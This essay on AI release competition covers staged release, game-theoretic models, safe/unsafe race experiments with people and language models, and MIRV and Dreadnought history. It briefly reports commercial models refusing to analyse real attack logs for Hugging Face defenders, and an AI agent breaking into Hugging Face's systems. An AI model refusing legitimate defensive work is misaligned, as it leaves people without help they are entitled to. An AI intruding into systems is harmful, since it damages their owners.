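One objection to staged release is that rivals also learn from each step what is possible and what customers want, and may hurry their own products in response. GPT-2 is a clear example of the first effect. By August 2019 the chip company Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI had published a description of the design while keeping the weights, so staged release limited who could use its model but did not stop a well-equipped laboratory from building a bigger one. It is harder to establish that a release made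 rivals hurry, and later launches such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 are better tests of that.

A release can also encourage restraint. The software company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI both held back their own large language models in 2019, and the institute described its approach as a staged release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add a selfish reason to wait: a firm can let a rival launch first and learn from the rival's mistakes. In their model, the incentive to launch first is more likely to outweigh the incentive to wait when firms' technologies are closely correlated.

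The stored-jump argument holds only if companies progress nearly as fast in private as they would with regular releases. They may not, if sales fund the next model and rivals' launches speed up work on it. The argument also depends on how many companies hold back. If one company stops releasing while its competitors continue, the public still sees each new level of capability in the competitors' products, and only that company builds up an unreleased jump. If every company stops, the public misses the intermediate steps, but the companies also lose the revenue and competitive pressure that releases would have brought.

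Whether small steps help also depends on how fast society adapts. Suppose institutions need eight months to adjust to each new model. If a new model arrives every year regardless of what companies release, institutions have four months to spare each time. If the releases themselves shorten the interval to six months, institutions fall two months further behind with each model and are a year behind after six. Small steps could still be better then, but only if one large jump would be harder to absorb than the growing backlog.

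### Two firms that each want to be first

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studied a preemption game, in which each player gains by moving just before the other. Two firms start developing their own models at the same time. Longer development raises the price customers will pay for a model and reduces the harm it does. But the first firm to release takes more than half of the market, so a firm that waits to improve its model risks selling it to fewer people.

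In Qi's worked example, quality runs from 0 to 1, and each unit of time closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to 1. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when quality is 0.91. A firm with a rival can either release first and take 70 per cent of the market, or release second at 2.40 and take the other 30 per cent. The two options are equally profitable if the first release comes at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. After that, each firm would rather go first, so competition brings the first release forward to 0.38.

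The best date for society, when harm is also counted, is 2.64. A lone firm that ignored harm would miss that date by only 0.24, and Qi's measure of social welfare would fall from 0.705 to 0.702. With rivalry, welfare falls to −0.587, so nearly all the loss in this example comes from the contest to be first.

Qi concludes that both firms release at time 0.38, but this is inconsistent with the model's own formulas. If both released then, each would get half the market and earn about 0.15. A firm that let the other release first and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21. One firm would therefore release far too early and the other much later, so the example supports the claim that the first release is premature, but not that the two releases are simultaneous.

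A similar problem affects Qi's argument that a compulsory waiting period before release would make firms declare their models finished sooner, at lower quality. The wait reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, so the date at which they are equal does not change. Firms would still finish the same model at 0.38 and release it later.

Qi also sketches what happens if a firm can serve part of the market first and learn how dangerous the model is before going further. This first stage is more valuable when the danger is more uncertain. But the firm gives up early market share by waiting, and it gives up more when being first is a larger advantage. Stages should therefore be fewer and shorter where that advantage is large. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counted 264 days between the announcement of GPT-2 and the release of its full weights. The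 Chinese company Moonshot took eleven days to go from announcement to full weights with Kimi K3 in July 2026. This fits Qi's prediction, but comparing two companies with different aims is a weak test of it.

### How long defenders should have a model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a lab should let defenders use a new model before attackers get it. The lab first chooses the length of this window. A defender and an attacker then compete over software flaws that neither has found yet. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work one out from the shipped repair. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has.

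Nobody has measured these chances directly. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five different security experts and estimate the chances from the models' test results. They then worked backwards from week 48 to find each side's best strategy for every possible window. The lab picks the window that maximizes the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay.

The estimates show why the window helps. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks, to ship a repair. If the attacker still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 12 weeks, slightly longer than the defender's average.

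Better models don't help the defender much if the attacker gets them at the same time. When both sides move from the older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change. Giving the defender early access to Mythos Preview lowers the frequency back to 0.27. The best length for this early access is 24 weeks if the two sides are competing over two flaws and 12 weeks if there is only one.

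These lengths depend heavily on the weekly cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues could not estimate that cost, so they chose a value from the range in which an intermediate window is best. The case for having some window is more robust. When they randomly varied the estimated chances of success, a window was the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95 per cent of trials.

Anthropic's nine weeks are only loosely comparable to the 24 in the model. The modeled window ends when attackers get the new AI's full abilities, whereas Fable 5 came with safeguards against cyberattacks. If those safeguards work, the defenders' head start continued after the public release.

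The lab in the model also has no competitors. If a rival released an equally capable AI system without safeguards in week 10, attackers would use that one, and the remaining 14 weeks of a 24-week window would protect nobody. A company can promise defenders a head start only until a rival offers something comparable.

Defenders also have to use the time that staged release gives them. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a bank that searches its own software for flaws while an attacker waits for access to the same AI model. Making the bank liable for harm gives it a stronger reason to search, but an attacker who expects repairs also hurries. Partial liability can therefore be better than full liability, unless the early-access window is long.

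### Whom withholding delays

Commey's analysis starts from the fact that a restriction delays some groups more than others. A state agency may be able to steal a withheld model, imitate it by collecting its answers or use a foreign equivalent, but a small organisation's security team often can't. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each obtain a substitute at a constant rate, λ (lambda), so the chance of still being without one after *t* years is e^(−λt).

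Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the chance of still lacking a substitute after one year is 39 per cent for attackers and 50 per cent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at the start would add more to the defenders' expected capability a year later. If the rates were reversed, it would add more to the attackers'. Unskilled attackers complicate the choice, because they have almost no other way to get such a model and would gain nearly its full benefit from a release.

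An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders, though one case cannot show how often this happens. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose staff asked commercial models to analyse the records of the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

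Early access for chosen defenders works in Commey's model if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders do this at rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, a one-year window succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a 24-week window 58 per cent and a nine-week window 33 per cent. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers quick (λ = 4), even an endless window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

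Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open weights, open weights with safeguards from the start, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent, early access for defenders in 31, controlled access in 18 and open weights with few restrictions in 7. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for controlled access rose from 18 to 32 per cent. The calculation shows which quantities a developer would need to measure before claiming that a delay helps, and most of them have not been measured.

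In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The 24-week window in *The Oracle's Gambit* is about five and a half months, so an open-weight equivalent might appear before the window ends. But a determined attacker may find a substitute sooner, and a poorly equipped defender may be unable to run even a freely downloadable one.

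### One company's stages and everyone's

The stages of a release are incremental decisions, but they compound only if nobody weighs their joint effect. A single company can weigh it by comparing each stage with the situation before the first one, and it can stop. In August 2019 OpenAI still said that its partners' findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan to release the full version.

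Even so, OpenAI partly judged the last stage by comparing it with the one before. Readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small rise since August as a reason to release the full model, but the rise since May was more than four times as large. The earlier stages also weakened the case for stopping. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, because motivated people could replicate the rest. A company can foresee both effects if it reviews all the stages together before it starts.

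Nobody does this across companies. When OpenAI released the second GPT-2 model in May 2019, one of its reasons was that many others could train something similar. In August the startup AI21 Labs released a text generator of the same size and noted that it was equivalent to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover, the Allen Institute's model. Each developer used what others could build or had already released as its baseline, so the baseline can keep rising without anyone deciding that it should.

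*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Such a board could review one developer's stages, but it would need to oversee several developers at once to review the rising baseline.

The three models leave out how each stage of a release affects rivals' next training runs. In Qi's game, each firm releases one model and then the game ends. Landolt and colleagues consider a single lab and a single new generation, and leave repeated releases and competition between labs to future work. In Commey's model, attackers find substitutes at the same rate whatever the developer announces.

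Yet every rival learns what a model can now do from an announcement like that of Mythos Preview, even if few of them can use the model. Google, which builds competing models, was among the first partners. If the news led rivals to train and release comparable models sooner, and this doubled the attackers' rate of substitution in Commey's baseline, a one-year window would succeed 56 per cent of the time instead of 70. Rivals' larger training runs would also bring forward the next generation of AI models, which none of the three analytical models counts as a drawback.

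## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

In the formal models, competitors identify and make the choice that benefits them most. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do when speed is rewarded but carries a risk, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A month later, another team tested language models in the same race. Researchers have also observed tabletop exercises in which people play governments and AI companies.

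### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a technology company racing against one anonymous competitor.

In every round both players chose at the same moment between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The players then saw each other's choices, progress, earnings and risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds the average. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount:

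| Player's own choice | If the rival plays Safe | If the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe choice always earned more in the round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. The loser of the race faced no setback, and everyone who finished the session kept a fixed fee of £2.

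Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe get 68 each if there is no setback. Once the risk of a setback is included, they get an average of 61.2 each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27.2 when it is 60 per cent and 6.8 when it is 90 per cent. Two players therefore do better by always choosing Safe only if the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent, so both gain from racing in the 10 per cent treatment.

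### Five rounds by hand

Suppose Ana and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and the race ends after five rounds. Ana plays Unsafe in every round. Ben starts with Safe and then copies Ana's previous move.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Steps so far (Ana, Ben) | Earned so far (Ana, Ben) | Ana's setback risk if she plays Safe from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 | 12% |
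| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3, 2.5 | 4.4, 2.6 | 24% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4.5, 4 | 6.4, 4.6 | 36% |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 6, 5.5 | 8.4, 6.6 | 48% |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 7.5, 7 | 10.4, 8.6 | 60% |

Ana wins by half a step. She has 110.4 units but only a 40 per cent chance of keeping them, so her result is worth 44.2 on average. Ben keeps 8.6. If both had played Safe throughout, each would have had 55 for certain.

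Yet each of Ana's Unsafe choices looks right if the other choices in the race stay the same. If she had played Safe in any single round, she would have tied with Ben and had a 52 per cent chance of keeping 59 units, giving her expected earnings of 30.7. Each Unsafe choice adds 12 percentage points to her chance of losing everything but raises her expected earnings by 13.5. Ben's later choices are just as easy to defend, because he faces no setback while he is half a step behind, and Unsafe earns him 2 units a round instead of 0.6.

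This reasoning fails if Ana knows that Ben is copying her. If she had played Safe in the second round, he would have played Safe in the third, and she would still have won by half a step, with a result worth 56.9. Her choices form a compound because she judges each one without counting its effect on Ben's next move.

The setback risk in this game depends on the share of Unsafe choices, so a long race is no more dangerous than a short one with the same share. In Gan's model, each unsafe step carries its own chance of disaster, so the danger grows with the number of unsafe steps.

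### What people did

Participants played Safe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that people would play Safe more often at the higher risk. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time in the 90 per cent treatment and 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations. Before the race, participants had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss for 2 or 70. Those who took the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

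The 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the others, produced 64.0 per cent Unsafe choices. The difference from either of the other groups was about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers ran the treatments months apart, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the low-risk group but 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. The treatment differences were not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, whether or not these also included the history of the race.

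The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When participants had played Safe in the previous round, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just played Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to 65 per cent. People who opened with Unsafe also had about 24 per cent higher odds of choosing it later, although this link fell just short of statistical significance.

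The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risk. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead took slightly more risk. One likely reason is that people who often play Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

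Even the link with the opponent's last move depends on the method of analysis. In the researchers' planned regression, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls from 0.607 to 0.282 and is just short of statistical significance. People in that analysis also tended to switch away from Unsafe after playing it. The researchers warn against reading these links as effects of one round on the next, since each move depends on everything before it. Pairing people with a computer that played random moves would give a cleaner test.

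The experiment shows that people with no shareholders, no enmity and only a few pounds at stake will often take risks that leave both sides worse off. In the 90 per cent treatment, they chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though constant Unsafe play by both sides was worth only about a ninth as much as mutual restraint. The experiment cannot measure how much rivalry contributed to Unsafe play, because every participant had a rival.

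### Why "always Safe" does not last

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random. Each member follows one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the opponent, or start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent.

When people copy success reliably, "always Unsafe" dominates at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, "start Unsafe, then copy" at 60 per cent, and Ben's strategy, "start Safe, then copy", at 90 per cent. Two players like Ben never start racing. Against someone like Ana, Ben stays half a step behind and keeps his 8.6 units. If he matched her from the first round, they would tie and he would get only 6.

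"Always Safe" is not an equilibrium in any treatment, because an opponent can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. In a five-round race, this strategy is worth 87 units even at the 90 per cent maximum, compared with 55 for playing Safe throughout. Restraint lasts in this game only if it depends on the rival's restraint, much as it does for the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

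The simulation is more useful for explaining which strategies could succeed than for describing how the participants behaved. When players reliably copy higher earners, it predicts that they will almost always choose Unsafe in the two lower-risk treatments and almost never in the highest-risk one, but people chose Unsafe more than half the time in all three. To get close to the real figures, the researchers had to make copying so unreliable that a player earning 50 units less than another would adopt the other's strategy with a probability of only 62 per cent.

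### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 per cent of choices by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent by Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

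People also varied far more than any one model did. A computer program grouped the races into eleven patterns of play, and human participants appeared in all of them. All of Opus 5's races fell into two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some models responded to the stated risk much more sharply than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent.

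Groups that play Unsafe about equally often can still make their choices differently. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical predictor to each group's choices and measured how heavily it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight for people, but 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which played Unsafe nearly as often on average. Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, but played Unsafe much less often.

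The researchers then ran races among three, four and five copies of OpenAI's two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, but this is a poor test of Gan's result that rivalry grows with the number of labs, because the payments changed too. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 unit a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player one.

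The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the number of players. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest description of the company's executive raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. The researchers tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers did not report this test for the seven models above, which may have done better. The results show how particular models respond to particular prompts, and give little reason to substitute models for people in research on races.

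### Governments and companies around a table

A person playing alone at a screen has no board to persuade and no government to answer to. Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, adds some of these constraints. Players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team devises up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible AI technologies. The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's, and a facilitator decides what happens.

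*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that companies in the game usually ended up racing. The players running them stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority inside their own firms. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

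Players in the anonymous online race could not talk, so it could not have revealed a gap between what companies tell governments and what they do. The facilitated game could, but the evidence for that gap consists of what three senior facilitators remembered and judged important. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the facilitated game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and built it around conditions that resemble a race, so it is not surprising that races developed. An experiment could randomly assign some groups to a version without rivals, keep everything else the same and count the safety decisions in each version. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of competition from the effects of the scenario, the facilitator and the kind of person who signs up.

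*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different exercise, which the American research organisation RAND ran six times. Participants advised a fictional US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Advice therefore varied with beliefs about what was at stake, whereas attitudes to gambling had not predicted choices in the online race. Real officials might act differently under pressure from allies, voters and companies.

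In the online race, the harm fell only on the player who took the risk, and only if that player won or tied, so Ben could protect himself by staying behind. A catastrophe caused by the leading AI company would also harm the others, so staying behind would not protect them. Investors could also punish a real company for restraint in ways that a £2 prize cannot reproduce.

The online players also knew which choice was dangerous, because the screen labelled the options SAFE and UNSAFE and displayed each player's current risk. RAND's participants had no such help and had to judge whether the technical claims from China and from an American company were true. Companies face the same difficulty, and people can disagree in good faith about which option is safe, as OpenAI and its critics did over withholding GPT-2.

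## Decision records from earlier weapons races

In two real weapons races, officials wrote down their reasons for each step, and historians can compare those reasons with what followed. One race began when the United States put several nuclear warheads on a single missile. Popular accounts date the other from the launch of the British battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906. A two-pound race can't show what its players would have expected to happen years later.

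### Several warheads on one missile

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) let one missile send warheads to several targets. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in hardened silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all its missiles to destroy half of the other side's. With three per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333. Missiles on submarines would survive, but each country would still have more reason to fire first in a crisis, and to fear that the other would.

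Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, traced the American decisions through US archives. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin covered both countries in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016). Together they give this sequence:

| Date | American step | Main reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | President Johnson authorises the programme | Soviet missile defences might grow, and extra warheads were a cheap way to add firepower |
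| November 1965 to early 1966 | The Pentagon commits two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, to MIRVs | Overwhelming Soviet defences seemed better than building American ones |
| August 1968 | Flight tests begin | Arms talks had not started, and officials wanted to avoid a fight with the military over a ban |
| 1969 | President Nixon continues the tests | A pause would limit his freedom in the talks |
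| June 1970 | The first Minuteman III missiles enter service | MIRVs would offset the growing number of Soviet missiles |
| May 1972 | The SALT I agreement limits missile launchers but not warheads | The United States expected to keep its technical lead |

The American reason for MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, shifted during the programme from Soviet missile defences to Soviet missile production. Arbatov and Dvorkin consider the American fear of those defences completely overblown, since a limited system around Moscow entered service only in 1974. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that allowed each just two defensive sites, so the extra warheads had little to overwhelm. But by then the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, later wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible response while many in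 Congress opposed military spending.

The United States put MIRVs on 550 land-based missiles by 1975 and on 31 submarines by 1978, which roughly doubled its strategic warheads to almost 10,000. The list of targets also grew, from 10,000 in 1967 to about 16,000 in 1971 and 25,000 in 1976. Planners added minor sites and assigned several warheads to important ones, so the larger supply of warheads created part of the apparent need for them.

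Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), the main study of the American decision, does not support blaming enthusiastic engineers and generals for it. Brendan Green and Austin Long, who drew on Greenwood's work, recount that some Air Force officers distrusted a complicated device that carried smaller warheads. The Air Force staff also saw that MIRVs weakened its case for buying more missiles, and accepted them only when that case was hopeless. Many naval officers feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding. Civilians in the defence secretary's office had to push both services, and they won the Air Force over partly by agreeing to fund a larger warhead.

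The Navy's missile office resisted the same large warhead, which would have tied the office to a programme it did not control. In this dispute with other American offices, it used the Soviet threat to support its case, arguing that many small warheads would get through missile defences more easily. Poseidon ended up with room for 14 of them.

Budgets mattered more directly. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, capped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, although the Air Force wanted 200 more. MIRVs let the Pentagon add warheads without raising that limit.

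### The chance to ban the tests

A MIRV ban was easiest to verify before testing was complete, and each successful test made a later ban harder to verify. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a country had a working design, only an inspector could count the warheads inside a missile.

In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing all new strategic weapons. By mid-1968 President Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a ban on MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a separate target), but they kept it out of the preparations for arms talks because they expected the military to resist. The first MIRV flight test took place on 16 August. Days later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin that autumn.

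By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven MIRV tests and planned 21 more within a year. Gerard Smith, who headed the government's arms control agency, proposed a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have banned MIRVs and missile defences and frozen the number of land-based launchers. Nixon forbade Smith to present it to the Soviet negotiators.

In April 1970 the United States offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment, but not production, on condition that inspectors could visit missile sites. The Soviet Union proposed instead a ban on production and deployment that would have permitted testing and allowed no inspections. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service two months later. Kieninger concluded that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had designed the American offer to fail.

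Historians and former officials disagree about what a serious offer to ban MIRVs would have achieved. Kieninger thinks early 1969 was a unique opportunity but grants that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted. Arbatov and Dvorkin point out that a test ban would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up, because it had not yet tested MIRVs. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that the White House could have overcome Pentagon opposition and then persuaded the Soviets. Potter (1977) called it a myth that a verifiable ban was feasible until about 1970 and impossible afterwards.

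Officials also argued over verification. In 1969 testimony quoted by the Stimson Center, Pentagon official John Foster warned that the Soviet Union might deploy a missile with three warheads without further flight tests. A presidential advisory committee under John McCloy replied in effect that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. The documents establish that Washington never made an offer it wanted Moscow to accept, but not that Moscow would have accepted one.

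### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet government approved a MIRV version of its heaviest missile in 1969, the year after the American tests began. It deployed this version, with eight warheads, in 1975. *MIRV* (1976), a classified American technical history, asked why the Soviets had gone to this expense when they had no extensive American missile defences to overcome. The first reason Arbatov and Dvorkin give is the wish to keep up with American MIRVs, which fits the dates.

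However, American actions do not explain how much the Soviet Union built. Two design bureaus, each with powerful patrons, developed competing lighter missiles. The leadership planned to choose between the designs on paper, then put off the choice until after flight tests, and finally accepted both. It deployed 300 missiles of one type with six warheads each and 150 of the other with four each, a total of 2,400 warheads. Military experts proposed at least limiting modernisation to one type, but the leadership ignored them.

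### A battleship that made Britain's own fleet obsolete

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016). Britain's Dreadnought carried ten, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted speed and heavy fire at long range. He also had good reason to think other countries would build such a ship if Britain didn't. The US Congress had approved two battleships armed with only big guns in early 1905, months before work on Dreadnought began, and Japan was planning its own.

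Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 and the American ships in 1910. If American shipyards would have worked at the same pace even without Dreadnought, Britain brought the new type forward by at most a little over three years.

Dreadnought outclassed every older battleship, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. Fisher's contemporaries criticised him for throwing away this advantage, 1914-1918-online notes, and historians have repeated the charge. But Britain also started first on the new type. The History Learning Site gives these yearly figures for dreadnought battleships, which correspond to launches:

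| Year | Britain | Germany | Britain's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The yearly figures add up to 29 battleships for Britain and 17 for Germany. 1914-1918-online gives the same totals for the outbreak of war, but it includes battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured than battleships. The totals match by coincidence, because the yearly figures leave out battlecruisers and include unfinished battleships. Britain was also safer in 1909 than its lead of one battleship suggests, because it had launched three battlecruisers in 1907.

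Germany had begun its challenge well before Dreadnought. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 planned a fleet with two large warships for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. An amendment in 1908 raised the pace to four large ships a year. Early in 1909 British ministers suspected that Germany was secretly ordering guns and materials ahead of schedule, and warned that it might have 17 dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty wanted to order six ships and some ministers only four, but after a public campaign the government settled on eight. Germany turned out to have nine such ships in the spring of 1912.

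Accounts differ on how much of the race Dreadnought caused. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* credits the ship with starting a rapid building race. 1914-1918-online gives more weight to Germany's wish to become a world power and considers it misleading to treat this race as the model for later ones. The navy laws support the second view, because they committed Germany to a large fleet years before Dreadnought was built. Dreadnought changed the kind of ship Germany built and raised the price of each one. It also reduced Britain's lead, although Germany first had to redesign its battleships and launched none of the new type until 1908.

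### Did the two sides drive each other on?

McNamara argued in 1967 that whatever one superpower built, or might realistically build, would trigger a reaction from the other. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) tested a popular version of this idea, in which American officials always overestimated the Soviet threat and so built too much. It compared 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the annual reports of American defence secretaries, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972. Officials had briefly overestimated long-range missile numbers around 1960, but their predictions were usually too low. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen since its peak in 1956–61.

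Wohlstetter added that an exaggerated threat can even discourage a response, because matching it looks hopeless. McNamara himself had opposed a large missile defence, arguing that the Soviets could easily overwhelm it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived Wohlstetter's case, objecting that critics use the idea of action and reaction to blame the United States for arms races.

These findings are evidence against the idea that exaggerated fear drove a spiral of ever larger budgets. They are less relevant to MIRVs, which cheaply added warheads without adding missiles, so American warheads could double in the 1970s while the number of missiles stayed fixed. Wohlstetter himself had complained that people who spoke of an arms race rarely said whether they meant money, launchers or weapons.

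In the MIRV record, each side reacted only loosely to the other. The United States responded to Soviet defences that were mostly never built, and did not reverse course when a treaty ruled those defences out. The Soviet Union responded to American MIRVs, but rivalry between its design bureaus helped determine the size of the response. Green and Long object to explanations that rely mainly on domestic politics. They argue that successive presidents wanted weapons that could destroy Soviet silos because they thought these would deter Moscow and reassure allies. If so, much of the American build-up was a strategy that leaders chose deliberately, and only part of it was the unintended combined result of separate decisions.

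### Who foresaw the result

In January 1968, seven months before the first American MIRV test, McNamara warned Johnson in a draft memorandum that the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles in their silos if it put accurate MIRVs on its heaviest missiles. Kieninger lists McNamara among the opponents of the American MIRV programme, while Arbatov and Dvorkin say he promoted MIRVs as an alternative to missile defence. He may have held both views at different times.

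In June 1969, Smith's agency expected that by 1978 the Soviet Union would be able to fit eight warheads to each heavy missile, so that 400 missiles could aim 3,200 warheads at the American silos. A Soviet missile with eight warheads arrived in 1975, three years earlier than expected. Even the officials who argued hardest for a ban had underestimated Soviet speed, much as Wohlstetter would have predicted. Smith told Nixon that summer that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Two of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's plan, and Laird briefly agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest before turning against it in September.

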